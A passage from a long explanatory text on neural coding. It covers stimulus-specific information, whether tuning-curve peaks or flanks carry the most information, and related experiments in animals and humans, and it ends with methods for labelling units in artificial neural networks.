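With only two possible responses, SSI is a linear function of the probability of a high response. The best-encoded stimulus, the one with the highest SSI, is therefore at the top or bottom of the tuning curve, not on a flank. A stimulus on a flank can have the highest SSI only if the unit has at least three distinguishable responses, so that an intermediate response can be informative in its own right.

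SSI is one of many ways to divide mutual information among stimuli. Another common formula, Σ p(r | s) log₂[p(r | s)/p(r)], gives the three gratings 0.66, 0.06 and 0.58 bits. The average is the same, but horizontal gets a much larger share. In *Decomposing stimulus-specific sensory neural information via diffusion models*, Laquitaine, Azeglio and colleagues (2025) point out that infinitely many divisions are possible and propose three requirements for choosing one: additivity, positivity and locality. SSI does not meet the positivity requirement, because it can be negative for a rare stimulus. If one stimulus has a 90% chance of appearing and another 10%, a response that makes them equally likely raises the entropy from 0.47 bits to 1.

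### Why very high responses are informative

Unit A's spike counts show why a response above the usual maximum is so useful. Assume that all orientations are equally likely and that we count A's spikes for 0.2 seconds, which gives an average of 10 at its peak. A count of 4 is typical of gratings 28 degrees from vertical, where A is best at fine discrimination, but noise can also produce a 4 at orientations where the average is higher or lower. The middle 80% of the probability therefore runs from about 13 to 36 degrees on either side of vertical, and the count provides 1.4 bits of information about orientation.

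Noise can raise a count above 10, but only gratings near vertical have an average count high enough to make 15 likely. Given a count of 15, the probability that the grating is within 15 degrees of vertical is about 94%, and the count provides 2.5 bits of information. A count of zero provides 0.8 bits because it is compatible with every orientation far from the peak.

Averaging over the counts that each grating evokes gives its SSI.

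| Counting time | Average spikes at A's peak | SSI of a vertical grating | SSI of a grating 28° away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 10 | 1.9 bits | 1.3 bits |
| 1 s | 50 | 2.6 bits | 2.7 bits |
| 4 s | 200 | 3.1 bits | 3.7 bits |

In 0.2 seconds, A provides about 0.6 bits more about a vertical grating than about one on the flank of its tuning curve, even though its threshold for small tilts from vertical is infinite. With more time this gap closes, because the counts become precise enough to distinguish neighboring orientations on the flank. A's response still doesn't distinguish left tilts from right ones, but this ambiguity adds one bit to the entropy both before and after the response, so it cancels out.

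### From flank to peak as noise grows

Butts and Goldman, in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, found the same shift in a model neuron with a Gaussian tuning curve 30 degrees in standard deviation. In the low-noise version, the standard deviation of the response was 5% of the maximum rate at the peak and fell to about half that at the floor of the curve. The best-encoded stimuli were 37 degrees either side of the peak, where the ratio of slope to noise is greatest. This is slightly beyond the steepest point, at 30 degrees. SSI also had a smaller bump at the peak itself, where the slope is zero. With four times as much noise, the peak became the best-encoded stimulus.

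The specific information of individual responses explains both results. When noise is low, intermediate rates are informative because few stimuli lie on a steep part of the curve. Noise makes these rates more ambiguous, since it can raise a lower average or reduce a higher one. Rates above the normal maximum can come only from lower averages, so noise reduces their information less, and they also become more common as noise grows. Low rates vary least from trial to trial but are the least informative, because every stimulus on the flat, low part of the curve produces them.

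Butts and Goldman then gave their models parameters that other laboratories had measured. For V1 they used averages from one set of recordings: a standard deviation of 22.2 degrees, a floor at 16% of the peak, and 39 spikes at the peak with Poisson noise. This average neuron encoded its preferred orientation best. A neuron firing three times as much encoded stimuli near its flanks best, but its SSI was nearly as high at the peak. Tripling the spike count reduces relative Poisson noise at the peak only from 16% to 9%, so neurons of the same type can fall on either side of the transition.

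The cricket's wind-sensitive neurons are more reliable. At the noise level experimenters had measured, a single neuron best encoded winds 67 degrees from its preferred direction, near the outer edges of its tuning curve. At three times that noise, which might occur in less steady wind, its SSI was clearly highest at the peak.

These calculations are for model neurons and assume particular kinds of noise. Butts and Goldman found the same transition when they repeated the calculations with other noise models and with two other measures of information, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of SSI.

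### What a neuron adds to a population

A neuron may be very informative on its own but add little when its neighbours already provide the same information. Marginal SSI measures what the neuron adds by subtracting the SSI of the population without it from the SSI of the whole population. Yarrow and Seriès treat single-neuron SSI as an upper bound on a neuron's contribution to a redundant population and marginal SSI as a lower bound.

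Butts and Goldman calculated marginal SSI for the cricket's four neurons at one, three and five times the measured noise. At the measured level, each neuron added most near its steepest slopes and little at its peak, where its two neighbours were already informative. At three times the noise, each neuron added most in the directions where its curve crosses a neighbour's, and at five times it added most at its peak. A single neuron considered alone was already most informative at its peak at three times the noise. The exact crossover points lie between the tested levels, but the shift to the peak takes more noise in the population than in a single neuron, because the population averages out some of the noise.

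The SSI of the whole cricket population stayed highest where neighbouring tuning curves cross, rather than at the four preferred directions, even at five times the noise. A neuron can therefore contribute most at its own peak while the population encodes a different stimulus best.

It is impractical to calculate SSI for a large population by listing every possible combination of spike counts, so Yarrow and Seriès estimated it from randomly sampled responses of model neurons with independent Poisson noise. As a population grows, the marginal SSI curve takes on the shape of the Fisher information curve, so each neuron's best-encoded stimuli move to the flanks of its tuning curve. For tuning curves that rise and level off, the marginal SSI and Fisher information curves already had similar shapes with about 100 neurons and counting times of about 100 milliseconds.

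Cortical areas contain far more than 100 neurons, which favours the flanks, but the relevant number is how many neurons with independent noise inform a decision. Butts and Goldman note that correlations can make this number much smaller. Yarrow (2014), in *Analysing the Information Contributions and Anatomical Arrangement of Neurons in Population Codes*, concludes that a tuning curve alone may not be enough to show which stimuli a neuron is informative about.

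### Curves that rise and level off

Many neurons respond more strongly as a stimulus such as sound intensity increases, until the response reaches a plateau. A strong response from such a neuron is often less informative, because every stimulus on the plateau can produce it.

Yarrow and Seriès varied the counting time of one such model neuron from 5 milliseconds to 1 second. At 5 milliseconds, most trials produced no spikes, and SSI followed the tuning curve. With somewhat longer times, a very low count indicated the floor of the curve and a very high count the plateau, but an intermediate count could have come from anywhere on it, so SSI was lowest on the flank. The flank became the best-encoded region only with still longer times.

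At intermediate noise levels, whether a neuron's strong or weak responses are more informative depends on how many stimuli produce each. If the plateau covers most of the stimulus range, silence rules out more stimuli than a burst of spikes does. The neuron is then most informative about stimuli that barely activate it, and its "optimal stimulus" could be among those it encodes worst.

When noise is low, a tuning curve with one flank has an advantage over a bell-shaped curve because an intermediate response corresponds to a single stimulus, rather than to one on each side of a peak. In the simulations, the SSI on the flank was about 3.5 and 4.5 bits at two noise levels, compared with about 2.5 and 3.5 bits for the bell-shaped curve. The one-bit difference is the information about which side of the peak the stimulus is on.

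In small or noisy populations, the best-encoded stimulus also depends on which stimuli are common. When Yarrow and Seriès made some stimuli more frequent than others, neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves became more informative about the flank facing the common stimuli. For neurons with rising curves, the best-encoded stimulus shifted towards rarer stimuli. These effects vanish in very large populations.

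### Which stimuli have to be told apart

All these results assume many possible stimuli, some close together and some far apart. When an experiment presents only two, fine and coarse discrimination no longer compete. In Butts and Goldman's model, when the two stimuli were 6 degrees apart, the neuron was most informative if they fell on a flank of the tuning curve rather than the flat top. This held at low noise, high noise, and four times the high noise level, although more noise made the stimuli harder to distinguish everywhere.

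When the two alternatives were opposite directions, the peak of the tuning curve was best for telling them apart at every noise level. A bell-shaped curve is usually narrower than 180 degrees, so at least one of the two directions evokes only a baseline response. The responses differ most when the other direction is at the peak.

This explains why many earlier analyses did not find a shift from flank to peak. They used measures that compare two stimuli at a time, and the choice of those two had already determined the answer.

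Yarrow and Seriès located the boundary between fine and coarse discrimination by simulating 81 neurons and gradually moving two alternatives apart. The best-encoded stimulus switched when the spacing was roughly the width of one flank. They define this width as the height of the curve above its floor divided by its steepest slope. For a Gaussian it is 1.65 standard deviations, or about 33 degrees for unit A and 49 for unit B, so distinguishing two gratings 40 degrees apart is a coarse task for A but a fine one for B. With three or four evenly spaced alternatives, the more distant pairs made the task somewhat coarser.

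For rising curves, the switch happened at about the same spacing, but the best-encoded stimulus moved from the middle of the flank towards one of its ends. The Chernoff distance, which measures how little two response distributions overlap, gave a similar boundary for both types of curve and is much quicker to compute.

### Recordings from the auditory cortex

Montgomery and Wehr (2010), in *Auditory Cortical Neurons Convey Maximal Stimulus-Specific Information at Their Best Frequency*, looked for these effects in recorded responses from rats. They found that the most informative stimulus was the one at the peak, a tone at the neuron's best frequency, which is the frequency that drives it most strongly.

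Montgomery describes the experiment in a companion report, *Encoding Schemes in Rat Primary Auditory Cortex*. The rats heard 25-millisecond pure tones at 22 frequencies and four intensities, from 20 to 80 decibels. Louder tones should evoke responses that stand out better from the noise, and so move the highest SSI from the peak to the flanks. This shift seemed to occur at 35 of 126 recording sites, mostly for the loudest tones. But when Montgomery split the data in half, no site showed the shift in both halves.

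The result is good evidence that these responses were noisy enough to favour the peak, but the split-half test may have missed small shifts because each half contained fewer trials. Most recordings also combined the spikes of several neurons. Pooling usually reduces noise and so favours the flanks, so it probably doesn't explain why the maximum was at the peak. If anything, single neurons should favour the peak more strongly. However, the experiment tested only the frequency of brief tones, and the results might differ for other properties of sound.

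The results differ for more complex sounds. Buck, Dupont and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Response Reliability as a Marker of the Transition of Neural Codes*, played awake mice a continuous sound made of two randomly sweeping tones. To reconstruct a moment of the sound from a neuron's spikes, they averaged the 100 sound segments that had evoked the most similar responses, then measured how well the reconstruction matched the original at each frequency.

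In a computer model of the auditory nerve, the correlation between a sound and its reconstruction was highest around each neuron's best frequency. For spike counts, high values extended onto the flanks. In the auditory cortex, the correlation did not peak at the best frequency, and on average it was higher outside the range of pure tones that drove the neuron than within it. The best frequency for pure tones can therefore be a poor guide to what a cortical neuron contributes when the sound is more complicated. This doesn't contradict the finding in rats, because the correlation is a different measure from SSI.

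### When Fisher information misleads

A Poisson neuron's Fisher information is proportional to counting time, so the position where it is highest doesn't depend on counting time. For A, that position is 28 degrees from the peak whether the counting time is 4 seconds or 2 milliseconds.

At its peak, A averages a tenth of a spike in 2 milliseconds, so it usually stays silent and occasionally fires once. A single spike provides about 1.1 bits, and silence almost nothing. SSI is therefore nearly proportional to the firing rate, at about 0.11 bits for a vertical grating and 0.04 for one 28 degrees away. Fisher information is highest on the flank because it is calculated as if a reader could use small differences in average count, but a single response of zero or one spike can't reveal them.

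Bethge, Rotermund and Pawelzik (2002), in *Optimal Short-Term Population Coding*, examine how the best code depends on the number of neurons, the time available for decoding, and limits on maximum and average firing rates. They conclude that Fisher information is of limited use for describing a code's precision, because it gives only a lower bound on the error.

The real error can far exceed that bound when a unit has a very steep flank. Suppose the unit is silent for half of a 90-degree range and fires at a fixed high rate for the other half, with a smooth rise between them. Making the rise half as wide quadruples the Fisher information on it and halves the share of stimuli that fall there. The average Fisher information therefore doubles, and it grows without limit as the rise gets narrower. But when the rise is infinitely narrow, the unit only distinguishes one half of the range from the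 other, so the typical error of the best guess is 13 degrees, however many spikes the unit fires.

Yarrow and Seriès found that in populations of hundreds of neurons, using Fisher information to find the most informative stimulus gives the wrong answer only when counting times are very short or noise is very high. They leave open whether brains ever operate under those conditions. An animal may need some minimum time just to detect a stimulus, which could rule out the shortest times. Their simulations also gave all neurons equally tall tuning curves and ignored spike timing, so Fisher information could start to fail at different counting times and noise levels in real populations.

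### Conditions that favour the peak or the flanks

| Noise | Number of neurons | Task | Best part of a bell-shaped curve | Best part of a curve that rises and levels off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, or very short counting time | One or a few | Identify one of many stimuli | Peak | Plateau or floor, depending on the time and on how many stimuli each covers |
| Intermediate | A small population | Identify one of many stimuli | Between flank and peak, or both about equally | Often both ends of the flank |
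| Low, or long counting time | One or a few | Identify one of many stimuli | Flanks | Flank |
| All but very high | Hundreds | Identify one of many stimuli | Flanks | Flank |
| Any level tested | Any number tested | Tell apart two stimuli less than one flank width apart | Flanks | Flank |
| Any level tested | Any number tested | Tell apart two stimuli more than one flank width apart | Peak | Upper end of the flank in small, noisy populations; lower end in large or reliable ones |

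## Experiments on which neurons perception relies on

A neuron's spikes may contain information that the brain never uses. Experiments therefore have to test whether fine judgements depend on neurons for which the stimulus falls on the flank of the tuning curve, and coarse judgements on neurons for which it falls at the peak. In some experiments, researchers change the stimulus, the neurons or the animal's training and see whether judgements change. In others, they record neurons while an animal makes judgements and look for correlations between the neurons' activity and the judgements. These correlations can arise even if the brain doesn't use the recorded neuron's spikes.

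### Weakening selected neurons by adaptation

Neurons respond less to a pattern after long exposure to it. This effect, called adaptation, lets experimenters weaken the responses of selected neurons in people without surgery. In 1985 David Regan and K. I. Beverley used it to study how people can distinguish orientations only 0.3 to 0.5 degrees apart, although cortical cells have orientation bandwidths of 10 to 25 degrees.

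People looked at a high-contrast grating and then judged test gratings. Discrimination got worse for gratings tilted about 10 to 20 degrees from the adapting one, but detection of those gratings barely changed. For gratings parallel to the adapting one, detection got worse and discrimination improved. A vertical adapting grating mainly weakens neurons that prefer vertical, so those neurons seem to matter for detecting vertical gratings and for discriminating between gratings on the flanks of their tuning curves. If the neurons have Gaussian tuning and Poisson noise, a discrimination loss at 10 to 20 degrees suggests that their tuning curves have a standard deviation of roughly 7 to 14 degrees, which is narrower than unit A's.

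Regan and Beverley also found that people did not mistake a change in contrast for a change in orientation. A single neuron responding on the flank of its tuning curve can't distinguish the two, because its firing falls both when the grating fades and when the grating turns away from the neuron's preferred orientation. Two neurons whose preferred orientations lie on either side of the grating's can, because turning the grating raises one response and lowers the other, while fading lowers both. The result suggests that the brain compares the responses of neurons with different preferred orientations.

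The improvement at the adapted orientation is harder to interpret. Weakening the responses of neurons that peak there could help if the brain normally gives these uninformative neurons too much weight. But adaptation can also make the neurons themselves more informative. In recordings from 28 complex cells, researchers measured how well each cell's responses distinguished two gratings 14 degrees apart in orientation. After adaptation to one of the gratings, average accuracy rose from 64% to 73%, and 20 of the cells improved.

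In *Different populations of neurons contribute to the detection and discrimination*, Hol and Treue (2001) used adaptation to moving patterns and concluded that people detect motion using neurons tuned to its direction, but discriminate directions using neurons that prefer directions 40 to 60 degrees away. This counts against the idea that fine judgements rely only on neurons tuned to the directions being compared, since adapting to those directions should then harm discrimination most.

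Adaptation is an imprecise intervention. Jazayeri and Movshon (2007) point out in *Integration of sensory evidence in motion discrimination* that it can affect several stages of visual processing at once. It can also shift neurons' tuning and alter their variability. These experiments therefore can't identify the neurons or the brain area responsible.

### Adding motion too faint to notice

Jazayeri and Movshon tried a gentler intervention. People watched a field of dots for one second. Up to 25% of the dots moved together in one direction, and most of the rest jumped about at random. In the coarse task, people reported whether the dots moved left or right, and in the fine task, whether they moved 10 degrees to the left or right of straight up.

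On most trials, a few more dots moved together in some other direction. The experimenters kept this extra motion so weak that people asked to detect it on its own were right at most 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Three people did each task, with one person doing both, and each completed about 5,000 trials. The extra motion biased their choices but did not change how accurately they told the two directions apart.

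In the coarse task, extra motion had the most influence when its direction was close to left or right, and almost none when it was at right angles to them. In the fine task, it had the most influence between 30 and 60 degrees from straight up. At those angles, it biased choices more than equally faint motion in one of the two target directions would have. Motion directly to the left or right had little or no effect. This rules out a simple population vector, because directly sideways motion would shift that vector the most.

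This looks like direct evidence that the brain reads the flanks, but it is weaker than it seems. Suppose the brain compared only two groups of neurons, tuned to the two target directions. If each group has Gaussian tuning with a standard deviation of 40 degrees, extra motion at an angle θ from straight up changes the difference between them in proportion to

exp[−(θ − 10)²/3200] − exp[−(θ + 10)²/3200].

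This is largest at about 40 degrees, at two and a half times its value at 10 degrees. The extra motion would therefore have its greatest influence within the observed range even if the brain used no neurons with more distant preferences.

Jazayeri and Movshon reject this explanation, partly because it would waste information and partly because other experiments contradict it. Of those experiments, the adaptation results and recordings from monkeys are most relevant to fine judgements. Both explanations predict that motion towards the two alternatives should have the greatest influence in the coarse task, so that result fits the theory but does not help decide between the two explanations.

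### Searching for a target among similar distractors

The brain might also prepare for a fine judgement by making the useful neurons more responsive before the stimulus appears. In 2007 Vidhya Navalpakkam and Laurent Itti proposed that this happens during visual search. If someone is looking for a tilted line among slightly less tilted ones, the useful neurons are those that prefer a greater tilt than the target's.

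People trained to search for a target line among distractors at another orientation occasionally saw a brief test display of lines at several orientations instead. Lines tilted further from the distractors than the target was drew more attention than lines that matched the target exactly. Changing the search task is an intervention, and the result fits a boost to neurons whose tuning curves have the target's orientation on their flanks. However, the experiment didn't measure those neurons, and people might remember an exaggerated version of the target.

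### Recordings from area MT

Most neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) of the macaque visual cortex respond selectively to the direction of motion. Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992) recorded from single MT neurons while monkeys judged which of two opposite directions a field of dots moved in. They matched the motion to each neuron's preferences and found that many individual neurons were about as sensitive as the monkey. The experiment shows that neurons at their peak carry enough information for coarse judgements, but because the motion was matched to each neuron, they could not compare these neurons with less suitable ones.

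Later recordings measured how the neurons' firing related to the monkeys' choices, usually by calculating choice probability. An experimenter takes two trials with the same stimulus but different choices, and guesses from a neuron's firing which choice went with which trial. The choice probability is the share of correct guesses across such pairs, so 0.5 means no relation. If firing is normally distributed and averages 0.18 standard deviations higher before one choice than before the other, the choice probability is 0.55.

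In the coarse task, the correlation with choice was modest for any one MT neuron but widespread across neurons. *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons* therefore concludes that the brain probably pools signals from many neurons. According to Jazayeri and Movshon, neurons tuned to the two alternatives predicted choices better than neurons tuned to directions at right angles to these. Recordings during a motion detection task gave a similar result, although neurons tuned to other directions also contributed.

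In 2005 Gopathy Purushothaman and David Bradley recorded from MT while monkeys made fine judgements of direction. *Defining the V5/MT neuronal pool for perceptual decisions* explains that they used the same stimuli and task for neurons with many different preferences. The monkeys could detect differences of 1 to 2 degrees, and very few neurons were nearly as sensitive. Choice probabilities were small on average but larger in the more sensitive neurons. Unlike in the coarse task, the neurons that best predicted choices preferred directions well away from the ones the monkeys were comparing.

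The pattern may extend beyond fine and coarse judgements of direction. In *A neural correlate of perceptual segmentation in macaque middle temporal cortical area*, monkeys reported whether overlapping patterns moved as one surface or two. The neurons whose preferred directions made them most sensitive to this difference correlated most strongly with the monkeys' reports. A neuron's preferred direction therefore helps predict its role only when the task is also known.

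### Why correlations with choice are ambiguous

If a neuron shares noise with the neurons that drive a decision, its firing will correlate with the choice even if it has no effect on the decision. With normally distributed noise, a correlation of 0.2 between such a neuron and the signal that determines the choice gives a choice probability of 0.59. Signals can also travel back to sensory areas after a decision has begun to form, so that the choice influences the firing instead of the reverse.

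Recent work has made these concerns more serious. Zhao, Yates and colleagues (2020), in *Stimulus-choice (mis)alignment in primate area MT*, call the interpretation of choice-related activity "quite ambiguous" and use fluctuations shared across many MT neurons to separate its sensory and choice-related parts. *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding* changed when in a trial monkeys relied on the motion most, and found large signals in MT that were related to performing the task but did not directly affect performance. In recordings reported in 2023, choice probability in MT was closely related to the eye movement a monkey used to give its answer.

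An eye-movement signal doesn't easily explain the difference between fine and coarse judgements, since such a signal should depend mainly on where a neuron's receptive field lies and not on its preferred direction of motion. Shared noise is a more plausible alternative. Neurons with sensitive flanks could share noise with whichever neurons the brain reads. The recordings by Purushothaman and Bradley are therefore good evidence that neurons with sensitive flanks are involved in fine judgements, but they do not prove that the brain reads those neurons.

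### Stimulating neurons with an electric current

Microstimulation avoids much of this ambiguity by activating a small cluster of neurons with a weak current. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) stimulated MT on half of the trials while monkeys judged the direction of motion. The monkeys chose the stimulated neurons' preferred direction more often and more quickly, and chose the opposite direction more slowly. MT activity therefore influences coarse judgements of direction.

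A cluster's preferred direction doesn't determine how much the cluster influences a monkey's judgments of direction. Most MT neurons are also tuned to binocular disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' images that indicates depth. DeAngelis and Newsome (2004), in *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, stimulated sites with different disparity tuning while monkeys judged direction alone. In two of three monkeys, stimulation had large effects at sites that were not selective for disparity, but little or no effect at sites that were. Differences in direction tuning could not explain this, so knowing only each site's preferred direction would not have been enough to predict where stimulation had large effects.

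Microstimulation has not settled how the brain combines different directions. Results from eye-tracking tasks suggest an average weighted by activity, those from coarse discrimination suggest that the most active group alone determines the outcome, and those from direction identification suggest a mixture. Jazayeri and Movshon note that stimulation might also create an impression of motion and change the monkey's strategy. The most direct test of the theory would be whether a fine judgement is biased more by stimulating neurons whose tuning curves have their flanks at the judged direction than by stimulating neurons whose curves peak there. None of these experiments tested this.

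### A disputed bias in reported direction

If the brain gives extra weight to neurons whose preferred directions lie on either side of a boundary, it might also misjudge directions near that boundary. Jazayeri and Movshon (2007), in *A new perceptual illusion reveals mechanisms of sensory decoding*, tested this with six people. On each trial, people saw a bar marking the boundary and, for one second, dots moving in a direction within 22 degrees of it. They first reported whether the motion was clockwise or anticlockwise of the bar. On about 30% of trials, they then turned a line to match the direction they had seen.

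The reported directions were biased away from the boundary. The bias was greater when fewer dots moved together and when the motion was closer to the boundary, which were also the conditions in which people made the most mistakes. The researchers modelled the brain's noisy evidence about direction as a bell-shaped curve centred on the true direction. They multiplied it by a weighting curve with a peak on each side of the boundary and took the highest point of the product as the reported direction. Weak motion gives a broader evidence curve, so the weighting moves its peak further. For each person, a single weighting curve fitted the bias at all three strengths of motion.

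In a control experiment, two other people judged whether similar motion went towards the bar or in the opposite direction. With this coarse task, the bias away from the bar disappeared and, if anything, became a bias towards the bar. The stimulus near the bar was the same, so the task must have caused the difference.

The experiment manipulates the task, and it shows that making a fine judgement can change a later report. It is less certain whether the judgement also changes perception. Zamboni, Ledgeway and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Do perceptual biases emerge early or late in visual processing?*, but removed the bar before people reported the direction. People's reports were unbiased, although they had already made the same fine judgement.

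In another experiment, Zamboni and colleagues left out the fine judgement and secretly turned the bar just before the report. Turning it 6 degrees either way shifted the average reported direction about 3.5 degrees the same way. Neither result would be expected if the bias arose while the brain was reading the motion signals, because the bar changed or disappeared only after the dots had gone. A model in which the bar reweights the evidence at the time of the report fitted the second experiment better.

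Fritsche and de Lange reached a similar conclusion for orientation in *Reference Repulsion Is Not a Perceptual Illusion*. People who reproduced a grating after a fine judgement turned it too far from the boundary. But when people compared the grating with another one visible at the same time, only a small bias remained, and sensory noise and ordinary adaptation explained it.

These results make the biased reports poor evidence about which sensory neurons the brain reads. They do not undermine the experiment with faint added motion in the same way, because it measured the left or right choices themselves rather than a later reproduction.

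### How training changes tuning curves

Practice improves fine judgements in people and animals. If those judgements depend on flanks, practice might steepen the tuning curves of neurons whose flanks lie at the trained stimulus. Schoups, Vogels and colleagues (2001), in *Practising orientation identification improves orientation coding in V1 neurons*, found this in monkeys trained to identify small differences in orientation. The slope at the trained orientation increased, but only in the neurons most likely to encode that orientation. Tuning at untrained orientations did not change.

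Results from other laboratories are mixed in V1. Geoffrey Ghose, Tianming Yang and John Maunsell found little change there in 2002 after similar training. The evidence from V4 is more consistent. In 2006, Steven Raiguel and colleagues found that training steepened the slopes of V4 tuning curves at the trained orientation. Practice may therefore change later areas more than V1, or change how the brain uses signals from V1 without altering V1 much.

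Training is an intervention on the animal, but it does not show that the change in tuning causes the improvement, because practice could cause both. The trained and untrained neurons being compared may also have differed before training.

Joseph Schumacher and colleagues followed the same neurons over days in tree shrews, small mammals with sharp eyesight, and so avoided comparing different samples. According to Neuroscience News' *Spot the Difference*, the animals were rewarded for licking when they saw lines at one orientation, but not when the lines were turned by 22.5 degrees. As the animals learned, V1 activity distinguished the two orientations better, and the improvement correlated with their performance.

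The change was limited to a small subset of neurons, which responded more to the rewarded orientation. They preferred either that orientation or nearby ones on the side away from the unrewarded orientation. The theory predicts this mixture. Among units like A, the one that best separates gratings 22.5 degrees apart prefers an orientation about 18 degrees beyond one of them. A unit tuned exactly to one of the gratings still separates them about 60% as well, so both kinds are useful at this separation.

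The changes also persisted outside the task and predicted how the animals would perform on other pairs of orientations, where some judgements improved and others got worse. Max Planck Neuroscience and the study's abstract both emphasise the increase in activity for the rewarded stimulus. But only one orientation earned juice, so part of the increase could reflect reward rather than the need to make a fine distinction. Because the changes persisted outside the task, a temporary effect of expecting juice is less likely, but the reward could still have had a lasting effect.

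Many neurons respond more strongly as contrast increases, so their tuning curves have only one flank. Sanayei, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptual learning of fine contrast discrimination changes neuronal tuning and population coding*, recorded from the same clusters of neurons in V4 while monkeys learned to sort stimuli as higher or lower in contrast. Training shifted the steepest part of the clusters' tuning curves towards the boundary between the two categories. If a curve rises steadily, its optimal stimulus can remain the highest contrast presented, even as its steepest part shifts.

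Steeper tuning slopes are only one way performance can improve. A 2025 reanalysis of V4 recordings from contrast training, *A neural geometry approach comprehensively explains apparently conflicting models*, found that with training, responses varied less from trial to trial and neurons shared less noise. These changes were much clearer than any increase in the separation between the average responses to the stimuli, which fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.054). That result doesn't show that the separation stayed the same.

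Learning also isn't always limited to the neurons with the most informative tuning. In *Specific expertise from diffuse feedback*, monkeys learned to find contours hidden among randomly oriented lines, and responses in V4 increased both at sites selective for orientation and at sites that were barely selective. This does not contradict the results from V1, because finding a hidden contour is a different task from distinguishing two similar orientations. But it does mean that a neuron's increased response after training is not enough to show that its tuning makes it useful for the task.

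### Preferred sounds outside the natural range

Hearing is an unusually clear case of neurons' preferred stimuli being a poor guide to what they encode. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right, and many animals use this delay to locate low-frequency sounds. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that the brain contains neurons tuned to different delays, so that the most active neurons indicate the sound's direction.

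In 2001 David McAlpine, Dan Jiang and Alan Palmer tested this idea in anaesthetised guinea pigs. They recorded from 520 neurons in the inferior colliculus, a midbrain area that receives signals from both ears. A guinea pig's head is so small that natural sounds reach its two ears at most about 150 microseconds apart. Yet most neurons fired hardest at delays of roughly 150 to 300 microseconds. Few preferred delays near zero, where animals locate sounds most precisely.

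The flanks of the neurons' tuning curves were in a much more useful place. Of 432 neurons that preferred sounds that reached the opposite ear first, 346 had a steeper slope on the side facing zero delay, and the steepest part usually lay near zero. In neurons tuned to frequencies above 400 hertz, the firing rate at the steepest part changed by about 0.1% to 0.2% of its maximum per microsecond of delay, or 2% to 4% for a change of 20 microseconds. About a tenth of all the neurons were easier to describe by a delay that reduced their firing than by one that increased it.

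Neurons tuned to lower frequencies preferred longer delays and had broader curves, but the preferred delay stayed at about the same fraction of a sound cycle. As a result, the steep part of the curve stayed near zero delay at every frequency. The low-frequency neurons would have seemed to encode impossible sounds if judged by their preferred delays alone.

If most neurons in one half of the brain have flanks that slope the same way across the natural range, the brain could add up their activity. Lesica, Lingner and Grothe, in *Population Coding of Interaural Time Differences in Gerbils and Barn Owls*, tested whether that would lose much information. Gerbils could typically tell which of two loudspeakers had made a sound when the speakers were 14 degrees apart, which corresponds to a difference in delay of about 21 microseconds. The researchers tried to identify the delay from recorded midbrain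 responses, using either the spikes from each neuron separately or only the total number of spikes. In gerbils, the total preserved nearly all the information.

Barn owls gave a different result. They locate sounds using high frequencies, at which each neuron is narrowly tuned to delay, and their midbrain contains a map of space in which different neurons prefer different directions. The total activity of these neurons is much the same wherever a sound comes from, so the sound's direction has to be worked out from which neurons fired. An owl neuron's preferred delay is therefore a much better guide to what it signals than a guinea pig neuron's. An owl could still use flanks, by finding a sound's approximate direction from a neuron's strongest responses and refining it from the flanks of its neighbours' tuning curves.

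### When each arrangement is best

In 2004 Nicol Harper and David McAlpine calculated which preferred delays would let a population of neurons encode a sound's direction most accurately. For a small head and low frequencies, the best arrangement was two groups of neurons with peaks outside the natural range of delays and flanks across it. For a large head or high frequencies, it was better to spread the peaks over the natural range.

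The best placement of neurons' tuning curves depends on how much of a sound's cycle fits into the range of possible delays. At 500 hertz a cycle lasts 2,000 microseconds, so a guinea pig's range of 300 microseconds covers only 15% of it. A neuron's response changes slowly with delay at that frequency, and placing a flank of its curve across the range makes the best use of that change. At 6,000 hertz, which barn owls use, a cycle lasts only 167 microseconds. Several peaks of one neuron's curve can fall within the owl's natural range, and neurons with different peaks are needed to cover it.

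The calculation predicts that one species should use both arrangements if it hears a wide enough range of frequencies. A later analysis of recordings from macaques, guinea pigs, cats, gerbils and kangaroo rats found evidence that the arrangement changes with frequency within a species. This supports the theory better than a comparison between owls and guinea pigs, whose brains differ in many other ways.

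These auditory recordings are correlational. They show where tuning curves are steep and, in gerbils, how much the brain could learn about a sound's direction from the neurons' total activity, but the experimenters did not change the neurons' activity to see whether the animals misjudged direction. Researchers still disagree about whether mammals only add up the activity in each half of the brain or also use the identity of individual neurons.

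### Bats that aim the slope of a beam

A similar trade-off appears in the behaviour of Egyptian fruit bats, which locate objects by making pairs of clicks and listening for echoes. Each click forms a beam that is loudest near its centre. In 2010 Yossi Yovel and colleagues reported that the bats usually aimed one click to the left of a target and the next to the right, instead of pointing the centre of the beam at it. This placed the target near where each beam's loudness falls off most steeply, so a small sideways movement changes the strength of the echo most.

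Aiming the slope of the beam at a target returns a weaker echo, which makes the target harder to detect. The centre of the beam is therefore better for detecting an object, and the slope is better for tracking its position. Similarly, people seem to detect motion using neurons at the peak of their tuning curves and judge its exact direction using neurons on the flanks. This is only an analogy, because the researchers measured beams of sound, not the tuning curves of neurons.

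## Artificial units: what the strongest activations leave out

Artificial units are much easier to study than neurons. A researcher can compute a unit's exact activation for every image in a large collection, and can change that activation to see how the rest of the network responds. Yet researchers still tend to label a unit from the few inputs that activate it most, or from an image synthesised to activate it strongly. Such a label has the same gaps as a neuron's optimal stimulus. Synthesising a varied set of images fills some of these gaps, but every image in the set still activates the unit close to its maximum.

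### How units get their labels

People can label a unit by looking at its top images, but researchers have automated the work because a network may have thousands of units. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses images in which people have labelled every region. It finds where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5% and chooses the label whose regions overlap most with those places. A later method, MILAN, generates a caption for the 15 images that activate the unit most.

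Oikarinen and Weng (2022) removed the need for labelled images with *CLIP-Dissect*. Their method uses CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, to score how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image in a collection. It then records the unit's activation for every image and picks the word whose scores best match those activations.

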